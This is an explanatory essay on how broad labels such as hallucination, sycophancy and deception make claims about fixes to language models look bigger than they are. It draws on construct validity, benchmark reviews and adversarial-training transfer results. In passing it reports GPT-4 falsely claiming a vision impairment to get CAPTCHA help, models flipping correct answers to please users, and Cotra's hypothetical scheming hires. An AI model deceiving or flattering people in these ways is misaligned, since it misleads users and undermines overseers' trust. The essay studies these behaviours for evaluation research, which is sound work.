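# How broad failure labels inflate claims about fixes for AI models

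## Three labels and the failures they cover

Large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text in reply to text. Researchers, companies and journalists sort the models' many failures under a handful of words. Three of the most common are *hallucination* (stating something false as if it were fact), *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear) and *deception* (leaving people with false beliefs). Each is an umbrella label that covers several distinct failures, called subtypes, which may have different causes.

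The labels matter because people use them to make claims. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a system card, a safety document that accompanies a release, which reported advances in "reducing hallucinations" and "minimizing sycophancy". Such a claim rests on a mitigation and a test of it. A mitigation is any change in training, prompting, model internals or the surrounding system that aims to reduce a failure. The word also covers detectors, which flag a failure without preventing it. No test covers every subtype of a failure, but the claim tends to use the label for all of them.

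### How developers train and test a model

A model starts as a network of connections with random strengths. Training feeds it examples, scores its output and adjusts the connections slightly to improve the score, and repeats this millions or billions of times. In a 2021 guest post on the blog Cold Takes, the researcher Ajeya Cotra compares the process to hiring an employee rather than building a machine, because developers see good performance without seeing much of what produces it.

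Developers train language models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns the patterns of a very large amount of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. Crowd-workers compare responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a preference model to predict those choices, then adjust the assistant so that its responses score highly with that model. If the crowd-workers liked something for a bad reason, the assistant can learn to produce more of it. Current reasoning models also learn through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains.

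A benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On a test like that, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

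Developers normally test a mitigation by running the same benchmark without the change and then with it. If 100 factual questions produce 30 false answers before the change and 18 after, the developer can report a 40% reduction. System cards compare whole models in the same way. For example, OpenAI reports that average success in resisting indirect prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads) rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also warns in the card that many of its safety tests use deliberately difficult cases, so their error rates do not represent ordinary use.

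The failures a score counts depend on the grader. To measure GPT-5.2's hallucination rate, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had a second language model with web access look for factual errors in the responses. The resulting rate includes only the factual errors this grader could find on that mix of prompts.

### Hallucination

Merriam-Webster, quoted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), defines an AI hallucination as "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm." *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) traces an early use of the word to computer vision in 2000, where it described a desired result, the addition of plausible pixels to a low-resolution image. Machine-translation researchers later applied it to fluent output unrelated to the source sentence. According to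 *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the meaning then spread from text that lacks support in a source to text that is false about the world. Maleki and colleagues collected 333 definitions and found no consistent one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) proposes reserving the word for confident errors, which would exclude a wrong answer accompanied by "I am not sure."

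Two examples from Kalai and colleagues fit the dictionary definition equally well. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. They also asked it how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, when the correct answer is 1.

A model can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about them, so if it hasn't learned the date, it can only guess or abstain. Kalai and colleagues derive a rough lower bound for such errors. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts after pretraining. The letter question is different because the prompt contains everything needed to answer it. Part of the difficulty is that models receive text in chunks, here D/EEP/SEE/K,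 rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out in its chain of thought and reliably gets the count right.

Teaching a model to spell words out would therefore fix the counting error but not the invented birthday. To address the birthday, a developer can let the model look up the date or train it to decline to answer. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *HalluLens*, a benchmark paper, that declining prevents the invented date but adds no knowledge. Retrieving documents adds knowledge, though someone may still have to check the result.

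### Sycophancy

In everyday English, a sycophant fawns on important people to gain an advantage. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) objects to the term, arguing that a language model has no interests and no concept of advantage. Early writing on AI safety did include this motive. Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The candidates include saints, who want to help; sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term; and schemers, who have plans of their own. The child's interview will not tell them apart, and Cotra worries that training could fail in the same way.

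Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) write in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that later research mostly set the motive aside and focused on the behaviour. They also found that experts disagree about which behaviours qualify. Sharma and colleagues define sycophancy as a tendency to give responses that align with the user's beliefs over truthful ones, a definition that *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describes as popular in the literature.

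Sharma and colleagues' experiments produced two contrasting kinds of output. In one, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020. When the user said this did not seem right and asked whether the model was sure, it apologised and switched to India. In the other, AI assistants' comments on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions became more positive when the prompt added that the user liked the text or had written it.

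The two failures may share a root in human feedback. Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which response people preferred. But an objection is weak evidence that an answer is wrong, while "I wrote this poem" is no evidence of whether the poem is good. A model that revises its answer after an objection may be giving that weak evidence far too much weight. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) takes its title from this possibility. Training a model to weigh objections sensibly could stop it from changing its rice harvest answer to India, but it is hard to see why that alone would make the model a more honest critic of poetry. In the 2023 results, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased as Sharma and colleagues optimised responses more strongly against a preference model, which also hints that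 the subtypes can change independently.

### Deception

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of deception from a 2024 survey by Park and colleagues, who define it as producing outputs that "systematically induce or maintain false beliefs in recipients". In ordinary moral language, deceiving people usually implies intending to, and one of the philosophical works behind the paper's taxonomy, from 1977, is titled "The intent to deceive". The survey's definition leaves out intent, so researchers can apply it without first settling whether a model can have intentions. This also makes the label broad enough to include both hallucination and sycophancy.

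The label "deception" covers both a citation to a paper that does not exist and GPT-4's false claim to have a vision impairment, which it made to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors. Shi and colleagues see the citation as a side effect of training that rewarded fluent, citation-shaped text, and they class it as behavioural deception. They class the CAPTCHA case as strategic deception, a term they reserve for systems that show functional evidence of having an objective, representing that misleading the recipient would advance it, and selecting the misleading output on that basis. A tool that checks references against a library catalogue would catch the invented paper but not the claim about a vision impairment, because that claim contains no reference to check.

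### One sentence with three possible causes

The outputs in these pairs at least look different, but Shi and colleagues also describe a case in which the outputs are identical. A user asks about a supplement, and the model falsely replies, "This supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety." The table lists the three explanations they offer, each with a remedy of the kind they recommend and what that remedy would miss.

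| Why the model produced the sentence | Remedy for that cause | What the remedy leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks accurate information and fills the gap with plausible text | Let it retrieve the clinical evidence, or train it to express uncertainty | With the evidence at hand, it can still agree with a hopeful user |
| It has mixed or negative evidence, but training rewarded agreement over accuracy | Change the preference training so that agreement earns no reward of its own | A model that lacks the facts still lacks them |
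| It has an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves | Constrain the objective and monitor for goals that diverge from the intended ones | Gaps in knowledge and a trained habit of agreement do not depend on that objective |

Changing the circumstances might show which row applies, though reading the sentence more closely will not. If the claim disappears once the model has the trial results, missing information was the likely cause. If the model calls the evidence weak as soon as the user sounds doubtful, a tendency to agree with the user becomes the better explanation. If the model is pursuing an objective, its answer should change when the experimenter varies what it stands to gain from the user's belief. None of these checks is decisive alone, partly because the causes can mix. Shi and colleagues allow for cases in which a weak goal influences an answer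 that training habits would mostly have produced anyway.

### Probes, steering and AUROC

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on those numbers to detect a property such as lying. Suppose a model has only two activations, and the probe has learned to double the first, subtract the second and flag any result above zero as a lie. A statement with activations 0.9 and 0.2 scores 1.6 and gets flagged, while one with 0.1 and 0.7 scores −0.5 and passes. Real models have thousands of activations, but the probe still computes a weighted sum. The probe learns whatever separated lies from honest statements in its training examples, which may not be dishonesty in general.

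Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. A researcher might average the activations over many responses full of praise, subtract the average over plain responses, and treat the difference as a "praise direction". Removing that direction while the model writes should make its responses less effusive, and adding it should make them more so. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Vennemeyer and colleagues could steer sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise independently.

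The usual score for a detector is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a lie detector gives two lies scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest answers scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and an AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to score honest answers above lies. A good AUROC is not enough to make a usable alarm, because someone still has to choose a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, the detector in this example catches one lie, misses the other and wrongly flags one honest answer.

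An AUROC describes performance on one collection of lies, just as a drop from 30 false answers to 18 describes one set of questions. Given a technique that "reduces hallucinations by 40%", Liu and colleagues ask what the figure measures and whether the improvement will transfer to other contexts. It is also uncertain whether a mitigation built on one subtype of hallucination, sycophancy or deception will transfer to other subtypes under the same label. A common cause, meaning a single process in the model or its training that produces several subtypes, would be a good reason to expect a fix to carry over. Without evidence of a common cause, a claim about the whole label requires testing the other subtypes. How much such testing must show is a question of what psychologists call construct validity.

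## What a test must show before it can speak for a whole category

Psychologists faced this problem when they tried to measure anxiety, intelligence and hostility, because they had no independent standard to check their tests against. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to defend a test in that situation. It defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the named construct.

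### Building a case for a test

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test, X, whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) That correlation is enough for a tester who only wants to predict sweating. Calling X a measure of anxiety requires more evidence, because X might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would also sweat at that news. The tester therefore looks for results that would differ depending on whether X measures anxiety or ambition. In the example, X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt thinking. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which is evidence against the ambition explanation.

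Cronbach and Meehl call the system of predictions around a construct its nomological network. People who attach different networks to one word can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. If A uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and B includes repressed hostility, the evidence that convinces B that a test measures aggressiveness will convince A that it does not. Two researchers testing a model for deception would have the same problem if only one of them thought deception required intent.

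Their discussion of coaching is the closest to an AI developer's situation when testing a fix. If coaching raises pupils' test scores and also improves their intellectual work at school, the test has validity as a measure of intellectual functioning, but if only the scores improve, it has poor validity. A mitigation is like coaching in that the developer changes the model and the benchmark score improves, but someone still has to check whether anything beyond the benchmark improved too.

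### What a test leaves out

The psychologist Samuel Messick later named two ways a test can fall short. Construct underrepresentation means the test omits parts of the construct it is named after. Construct-irrelevant variance means something outside the construct affects the score. For example, a hallucination test with only birthday questions would omit letter-counting errors, and if its grader rejected correct dates in an unusual format, the score would partly measure formatting.

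Researchers can sometimes put rough limits on the second problem. Cronbach and Meehl consider a supposed test of creativity, which they define as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of its reliable variance (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. If it also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for some creativity, that tentatively suggests that at least 36% of the variance does reflect creativity. The true share would then lie between 36% and 84%, so simply calling the test "valid" would overstate how well it measures creativity.

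Underrepresentation is harder to spot from the score, because a fix can succeed completely on the part that the test covers. An early example comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that have similar uses. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) measured a word's gender bias by its position along the direction between "he" and "she", and removed that component from words that are not inherently gendered. Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained new embeddings that concentrated gender information in one removable coordinate. Both methods greatly reduced bias on the he–she measure. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that they had mostly removed a good indicator of bias, while much of the bias remained in the similarities between supposedly neutral words. "Nurse" was no longer close to explicitly feminine words, but it was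 still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". When an algorithm sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two groups by similarity, the groups matched the words' original gender associations with 92.5% accuracy for the first method and 85.6% for the second, compared with 99.9% and 100% without debiasing. A classifier trained on 1,000 words could also predict the associations of 4,000 others, with 88.9% and 96.5% accuracy.

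### Jingle and jangle

Psychologists have names for two mistakes that labels encourage. The jingle fallacy, which Edward Thorndike described in 1904, is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. The jangle fallacy, which Truman Kelley added in 1927, is assuming that two things are different because their names differ. Umbrella labels mainly lead to the jingle fallacy, since a fix for invented birthdays and a fix for miscounted letters can both be called "reducing hallucination". But they can also lead to the jangle fallacy. Some definitions of deception include hallucinations, so a developer who reports separate progress on each may be counting one improvement twice.

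Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, offer a check for each mistake. Convergent evidence shows that different tests of the same construct agree. Discriminant evidence shows that a test does not agree too closely with tests of other constructs. To collect both, a researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and tabulates all the correlations. Several methods are needed because every score reflects both the trait and how it was measured. For instance, an interviewer who likes someone may rate that person highly on every trait.

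One of their examples comes from a 1957 study of attitudes toward authority. In interviews with 57 people, attitude toward one's father correlated at 0.64 with attitude toward one's boss. Anyone who stopped there could have announced a general "attitude toward authority". The researchers had also measured both attitudes with a checklist of descriptive traits, and the correlations between the two methods were much lower:

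| | Father, by checklist | Boss, by checklist |
|---|---|---|
| **Father, by interview** | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| **Boss, by interview** | 0.08 | −0.10 |

Different methods of measuring attitude toward the father agreed to some extent. The two measures of attitude toward the boss did not, so the study could hardly disprove a general attitude, but Campbell and Fiske found no evidence for one. Much of the 0.64 was probably due to the interview.

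The jangle example is social intelligence. In 1936 Robert Thorndike compared subtests of social intelligence with subtests of mental alertness. Campbell and Fiske arrange six of these subtests in a correlation matrix. The three social subtests correlate at only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, and at 0.29 to 0.48 with the mental alertness subtests. Given these correlations, there was little reason to treat social intelligence as a separate ability.

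Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted these checks to AI. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight that did not separate the models well or had formatting problems, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models. Benchmarks that shared a safety label such as "bias" or "refusal" often correlated weakly, and some correlations were close to zero or negative. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks had the opposite problem, because they correlated about as strongly across the two labels as within each one.

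The method of measurement also strongly affected how benchmarks ranked models. A benchmark's rankings for gender bias resembled its own rankings for racial bias more than they resembled another benchmark's rankings for gender bias. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did.

Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, tracked scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than scores on other bias benchmarks. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage does not say. A model might choose John out of prejudice or because it reasons badly. A developer who improved a model's reasoning could therefore see a better bias score without addressing prejudice. This matters in practice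 because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

### A common cause or a sum of parts

Weak correlations between tests with the same name do not prove that the tests are bad, because the name may refer to a construct whose parts need not correlate. Desai and colleagues mention one example, the Apgar score for newborns, which combines five signs.

*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) explains the two main kinds of construct. A reflective construct is a common cause of its indicators. Dominance, for example, makes a person more likely to agree with both "I would make a good military leader" and "I try to control others". A formative construct is a summary of its indicators. Socioeconomic status, for example, combines income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise increases a person's status rather than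 resulting from it.

The two kinds lead to different predictions about a fix. Suppose that a single tendency, T, causes three subtypes of hallucination. A model's score on subtype *i* is then

X*ᵢ* = λ*ᵢ*T + e*ᵢ*

where λ*ᵢ* is the strength of T's influence on that subtype and e*ᵢ* is everything peculiar to it. If T and the scores are on a standard scale and the e terms are unrelated to T and to each other, the correlation between any two subtypes is the product of their λs. With λs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the correlations are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Models that do badly on one subtype will tend to do badly on the others, and among models with the same T the correlations will disappear. A fix that lowers T by one unit should lower the three scores by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 units. The benefit is uneven, but every subtype gets some of it.

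If hallucination is formative, the total is defined as

S = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + w₃X₃

where the w's are the weights that someone has chosen for the subtypes. Nothing in this definition says how the subtypes should correlate. A fix that lowers X₁ by one unit lowers S by w₁, and X₂ and X₃ may stay exactly where they were. It would be true that total hallucination had fallen, and false that the fix worked on hallucination in general.

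The usual definitions of hallucination, sycophancy and deception describe what a model does rather than why, so they do not establish whether the failures under each label share a cause. Someone who treats one of these labels as naming a common cause needs evidence for that cause.

High correlations between measures are weaker evidence of a common cause than they seem. Edwards and Bagozzi (2000) point out in *On the Nature and Direction of Relationships Between Constructs and Measures* that the parts of a formative construct may happen to correlate as a reflective construct would predict, while imperfect measures of a reflective construct may not. For example, income and education tend to rise together, but winning the lottery raises a person's income without adding to their education. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1978 demonstration in which people's coin tosses, treated as answers to test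 questions, fitted a standard common-cause model perfectly.

Correlations can also arise when the parts influence one another. Scores on different intelligence tests all correlate positively, and many psychologists explain this by a general factor called *g*. *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006) proposes instead that separate abilities help one another develop, which would produce the same pattern without a common cause. Rigdon, Preacher and colleagues (2011) list further possibilities, including indicators that depend on partly overlapping processes. Some language model failures could well overlap in this way, and we would then expect a fix to carry over to some subtypes but not others.

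An experiment can give better evidence of cause than a table of correlations. Edwards and Bagozzi describe studies in which participants received a switch that could stop an electric shock, which increased their sense of control. If participants then answer a questionnaire about control, a researcher can conclude that their sense of control changed before their answers did. The equivalent for a language model is to alter the suspected cause and then measure every subtype. A transfer matrix organises these results by recording the effect of each fix on each subtype.

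Whether a fix for one failure also reduces another does not establish whether the two share a cause. Suppose that training which rewards guessing causes both invented birthdays and invented citations. Changing the reward should reduce both, but a tool that checks citations against a library catalogue would catch only the citations, because it acts on the model's output and not on the shared cause. A fix can also reduce failures that have different causes. A model that declined every question would make no false statements of any subtype, whatever the reasons for its earlier mistakes.

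A common cause is therefore a reason to expect a fix to transfer to other subtypes only if the fix acts on that cause. A developer can also test the fix on those subtypes directly, without settling what the label refers to.

### Psychometrics and language models

This theory was developed for people, so it may not apply directly to language models. Cronbach and Meehl define constructs as attributes of people, and the usual statistical methods rely on patterns in how people differ. Language models differ from one another for other reasons. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, stresses that models follow scaling laws, meaning that their predictions improve in a regular way as developers add parameters, data and computation. Human populations have no equivalent. Kearns argues that when researchers use standard factor models to explain many benchmark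 scores by a few hidden abilities, the main "ability" they find is often little more than a proxy for model size.

If larger models do better on every subtype of a failure, scores on those subtypes will correlate across models even if nothing but size connects them. This seriously complicates the search for a common cause behind the failure label. Size would be a common cause in a sense, but knowing that doesn't help a developer whose fix leaves the model's size unchanged.

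Kearns keeps the aim but changes the statistics. In his statistical model, size can affect capabilities, capabilities can affect scores, and scores can contain measurement error. Applied to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public comparison of models, it removed the dominant factor that seemed to reflect size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis better than a method based on scaling laws did. Many models are closely related, so Desai and colleagues accounted for model families when they estimated uncertainty. Their findings held separately for models released before and after October 2024. However, they did not adjust for general ability, so some of the overlap they found between reasoning and knowledge may come from strong models being good at both.

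The objection is also weaker against experiments on a single model. Borsboom and colleagues make a related criticism of psychology. A factor that explains why people differ from one another need not correspond to any process inside one person, so even a thousand successful studies of differences in intelligence would not show that intelligence caused Einstein's test answers. They contrast this with height, since making Einstein taller with platform shoes would let him reach the upper shelves in the library, just as a taller person could.

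A developer can copy a language model, change one thing and run both versions through the same tests, which no psychologist can do with a person. A claim about a fix concerns exactly this kind of change within one model. The developer doesn't need to test a population of models unless they want to claim that the fix will work on other models too.

### From benchmark to claim

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark creators support the names they choose. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences. A keyword search left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out most of these, and 29 expert reviewers chose 445 of the remaining 522 for full review. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers. Their average agreement was only moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance-level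 agreement and 1 is perfect, so the review's percentages are best read as approximate.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. In 61.2% of cases, the definition described something with several parts. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity, and even an author's suggestion that a benchmark better captured users' intentions could count as evidence. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

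Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers state which parts of a phenomenon they have left out and measure its components separately. Their review covers papers that introduce benchmarks, not papers that propose fixes, and it excludes tests that companies publish without peer review. But a researcher who tests a fix on a benchmark inherits the benchmark's gaps. If more than half of benchmarks measure phenomena with several components, a single score often won't show which component a fix improved.

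A benchmark with gaps can still be useful. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a popular set of arithmetic word problems, generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths, but they are more cautious about treating it as a measure of logical reasoning. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) build a framework on this difference in *Measurement to Meaning*. They judge the validity of a claim together with its evidence, so the same results can support a modest claim but not an ambitious one.

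Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. One person concludes that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and another that it has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning. To judge such conclusions, Salaudeen and colleagues ask whether the claim is about a criterion, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy on textbook questions, or a construct, which cannot, such as mathematical reasoning. They then ask whether the claim concerns the same property as the measurement, and whether the argument relies on a construct to connect the two. The further a claim goes beyond what the evaluator measured, the more evidence it needs.

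They divide that evidence into five forms of validity:

- **Content:** whether the test covers all the relevant cases.
- **Criterion:** whether its scores agree with an accepted standard or predict later outcomes.
- **Construct:** whether it captures all the components of the construct and nothing else, which takes in both of Messick's concerns.
- **External:** whether the result holds in other settings.
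- **Consequential:** what happens when people act on the score.

A narrow claim may need only some of these. For example, if a new model has a lower hallucination rate than GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's test with ChatGPT-style prompts, OpenAI can say with little further argument that the new model makes fewer errors of the kind the test's grader finds in such conversations. To say that the model hallucinates less in general, OpenAI would also need results on failures that the grader may miss or the prompts may rarely elicit, such as miscounted letters, invented personal details that no web page contradicts, and summaries that depart from the source document.

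## The arithmetic of a partial fix

A benchmark score and the improvement users get are both averages over subtypes of failure, but they usually weight the subtypes differently, so the two can be far apart.

### Two averages

Suppose a model produces N failures under one label in ordinary use, and subtype *s* accounts for a share wₛ of them. A developer applies a fix, after which a fraction rₛ of that subtype's failures remains. An rₛ of 0.1 means that one failure in ten remains, 1 means that nothing has changed, and 1.2 means that the subtype has become 20% more common. Subtype *s* now contributes Nwₛrₛ failures. Adding up the subtypes and dividing by N gives the fraction that remains, so

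Real reduction = 1 − Σ wₛrₛ

The benchmark has its own mix. If vₛ is the subtype's share of the model's failures on the benchmark before the fix, then

Reported reduction = 1 − Σ vₛrₛ

The shares v are fractions of a model's failures, not of the test questions. If a test has 100 birthday questions and 100 letter-counting questions, and a model gets 90 of the birthday questions and 10 of the letter-counting questions wrong, then birthday questions make up 90% of its failures even though they are only half of the test.

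The made-up figures below describe a fix that works well on birthdays, does nothing for summaries and makes letter counting slightly worse.

| Subtype | Share in use (w) | Share in benchmark (v) | Fraction remaining (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented birthdays | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Summaries that depart from the source | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Miscounted letters | 0.3 | 0 | 1.2 |

Reported reduction = 1 − (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.0 + 0 × 1.2) = 81%

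Real reduction = 1 − (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.2) = 12%

Of every 1,000 failures that users encountered before the fix, 880 remain, of which 20 involve birthdays, 500 involve summaries and 360 involve letter counts. Although the developer has measured everything on the benchmark correctly, it can still report an improvement almost seven times as large as the real one.

The gap between the two figures is Σ (wₛ − vₛ)rₛ, here 69 percentage points. It disappears if the benchmark has the same mix of failures as ordinary use. It also disappears if r is the same for every subtype, which is why evidence of a common cause would be useful. A benchmark can also understate the benefit to users. If we swap the two columns of shares, the benchmark shows 12% and users get 81%.

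The formula assumes that a subtype's r is the same in use as on the benchmark. A model that has only learned the benchmark's style of question will do worse in use than the formula predicts.

### Bounds when only one subtype was tested

Suppose the developer tested only birthdays, and knows that w₁ is 0.2 and r₁ is 0.1. Birthdays then contribute 0.02 to the failures that remain. The other subtypes contribute anything from 0, if the fix happens to eliminate them, to 0.8, if it does nothing for them. As long as they do not get worse,

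w₁(1 − r₁) ≤ real reduction ≤ 1 − w₁r₁

which is a range from 18% to 98%. Its width is 1 − w₁, the share of failures that nobody tested. A better result on birthdays would not narrow it, since even a perfect fix for birthdays would only move the range to between 20% and 100%. Testing a second subtype does narrow it. Once the developer learns that summaries have not improved at all, the range shrinks to between 18% and 48%.

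The lower bound depends heavily on the assumption that nothing gets worse. If the untested failures can grow to *c* times their old number, the bound becomes 1 − w₁r₁ − (1 − w₁)c, or 0.98 − 0.8c in this example. At c = 1.2 the guaranteed improvement is 2%, and at c = 1.5 total failures could rise by 22%. Without some limit on *c*, a good result on birthdays sets no lower bound on the total improvement.

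### What can happen to the other subtypes

A fix for one subtype of failure may help another subtype less, do nothing for it, or make it worse. It may also turn one kind of failure into another.

Experiments on image classifiers provide clear measurements of the first two patterns. An adversarial attack alters an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, and adversarial training means training the classifier on attacked images. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained classifiers against one attack at a time on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Training against rotations and shifts raised accuracy under that attack from 5.9% to more than 80%. Accuracy under a different attack, which changes every pixel by a tiny amount, stayed at 0%.

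Training against a third attack, which limits the total change but can concentrate it in a few pixels, raised accuracy under the every-pixel attack from 0% to 53.4%. A classifier trained directly on the every-pixel attack reached 71.0%. Training on the every-pixel attack transferred much less well to the third attack, where accuracy was under 20%, so transfer has to be tested in each direction.

Training a model on one kind of failure can help or harm its performance on other kinds under the same label. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) studied a small model that fills gaps in computer code and sometimes invents methods, parameters, variables or imports (lines that load other software). Before training, its output matched the real code in 42.9% of cases on a benchmark covering all four subtypes. Training on methods, parameters or variables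 alone raised the score to about 57%, but training on imports alone lowered it to 25.5%. Erfanian and colleagues explain that import lines are short and distinctive, so the model learned to write short, import-like text even where the code needed something longer. Yet this model did best on imports of the four trained on a single subtype, so a developer who tested it only on imports would have seen a success.

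Training on all four subtypes gave the best score, 61.7%, but used about three times as much data. Some of the improvement over the original model came from learning when to stop writing, which an exact-match score also rewards.

### When one defence costs another

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that a conflict between defences can be unavoidable. In their toy problem, a classifier must predict a label of +1 or −1. One feature usually equals the label. Many other features are each only weakly correlated with it, but their sum is informative. A classifier that relies on the strong feature withstands tiny changes to every feature, but an attacker can defeat it with one large change. Adding up the weak features instead protects against the large change, but tiny shifts in all of them then reverse the sign of the sum. For the attack sizes in the proof, no classifier can average less than 50% error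 across the two attacks, which is no better than always answering +1.

The conflict between defences was milder on real images. When Tramèr and Boneh trained one CIFAR10 classifier on both the every-pixel and the concentrated attack, it classified 61.1% of images correctly against an attacker who could choose either. It could have reached 66.2% if the two defences had not conflicted. The classifier did worse than specialised classifiers do against the attacks they were trained on, but far better than the undefended one, which scored 0%.

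On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a classifier trained against three attacks seemed to resist them all, but other attack methods cut its accuracy to 52%. It had partly learned to hide the gradients that the training attacks used to find its weak points, so testing it with only those attacks overstated its robustness.

Later work reduced the conflict without removing it. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combined three attacks at every step of the search for a damaging change, which raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 40.6% to 47.0% when the attacker could choose any of the three. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models* (2021) showed that a classifier defended against one of these attacks could gain some resistance to all three after three more passes through the CIFAR-10 training data.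 Developers can therefore avoid much of the harm if they know which other attacks to train on.

Attacks left out of training remain a problem. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 models against 180 attacks and found that none beat random guessing in the worst case. Even the same three types of attack reduce the accuracy of *Robust CurveMoE*, a defence published in 2026, from 73.58% to 39.65% on ImageNet-100, a larger set of photographs.

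*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to providing a full transfer matrix. Wang and colleagues briefly trained a classifier on each of 11 attacks in turn and recorded how its accuracy changed under all 11. The 121 changes add up to −0.355, an average loss of only 0.3 percentage points, but some of the individual gains and losses were large. Training on JPEG compression lowered accuracy under the other attacks the most, while training on Gabor noise, a striped pattern, raised accuracy under several of them. When Wang and colleagues instead mixed 21 attacks during training, average accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 33.5% to 51.8%.

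### Displacement

If a fix turns one subtype of hallucination into another, the change appears in the formula as an r above 1. If it turns hallucinations into refusals or omissions, the sum excludes the new failures because the label doesn't cover them.

A model can lower its hallucination rate by refusing to answer questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions, 99% of them correctly, with one that answers 80%, 90% of them correctly. Given 10,000 questions, the first gives 495 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, while the second gives 7,200 correct answers and 800 wrong ones. The first has a much lower hallucination rate, but few people would want to use it.

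We can count displaced failures by subtracting a term D, the number of new failures outside the label for each original failure inside it:

Net reduction = 1 − Σ wₛrₛ − D

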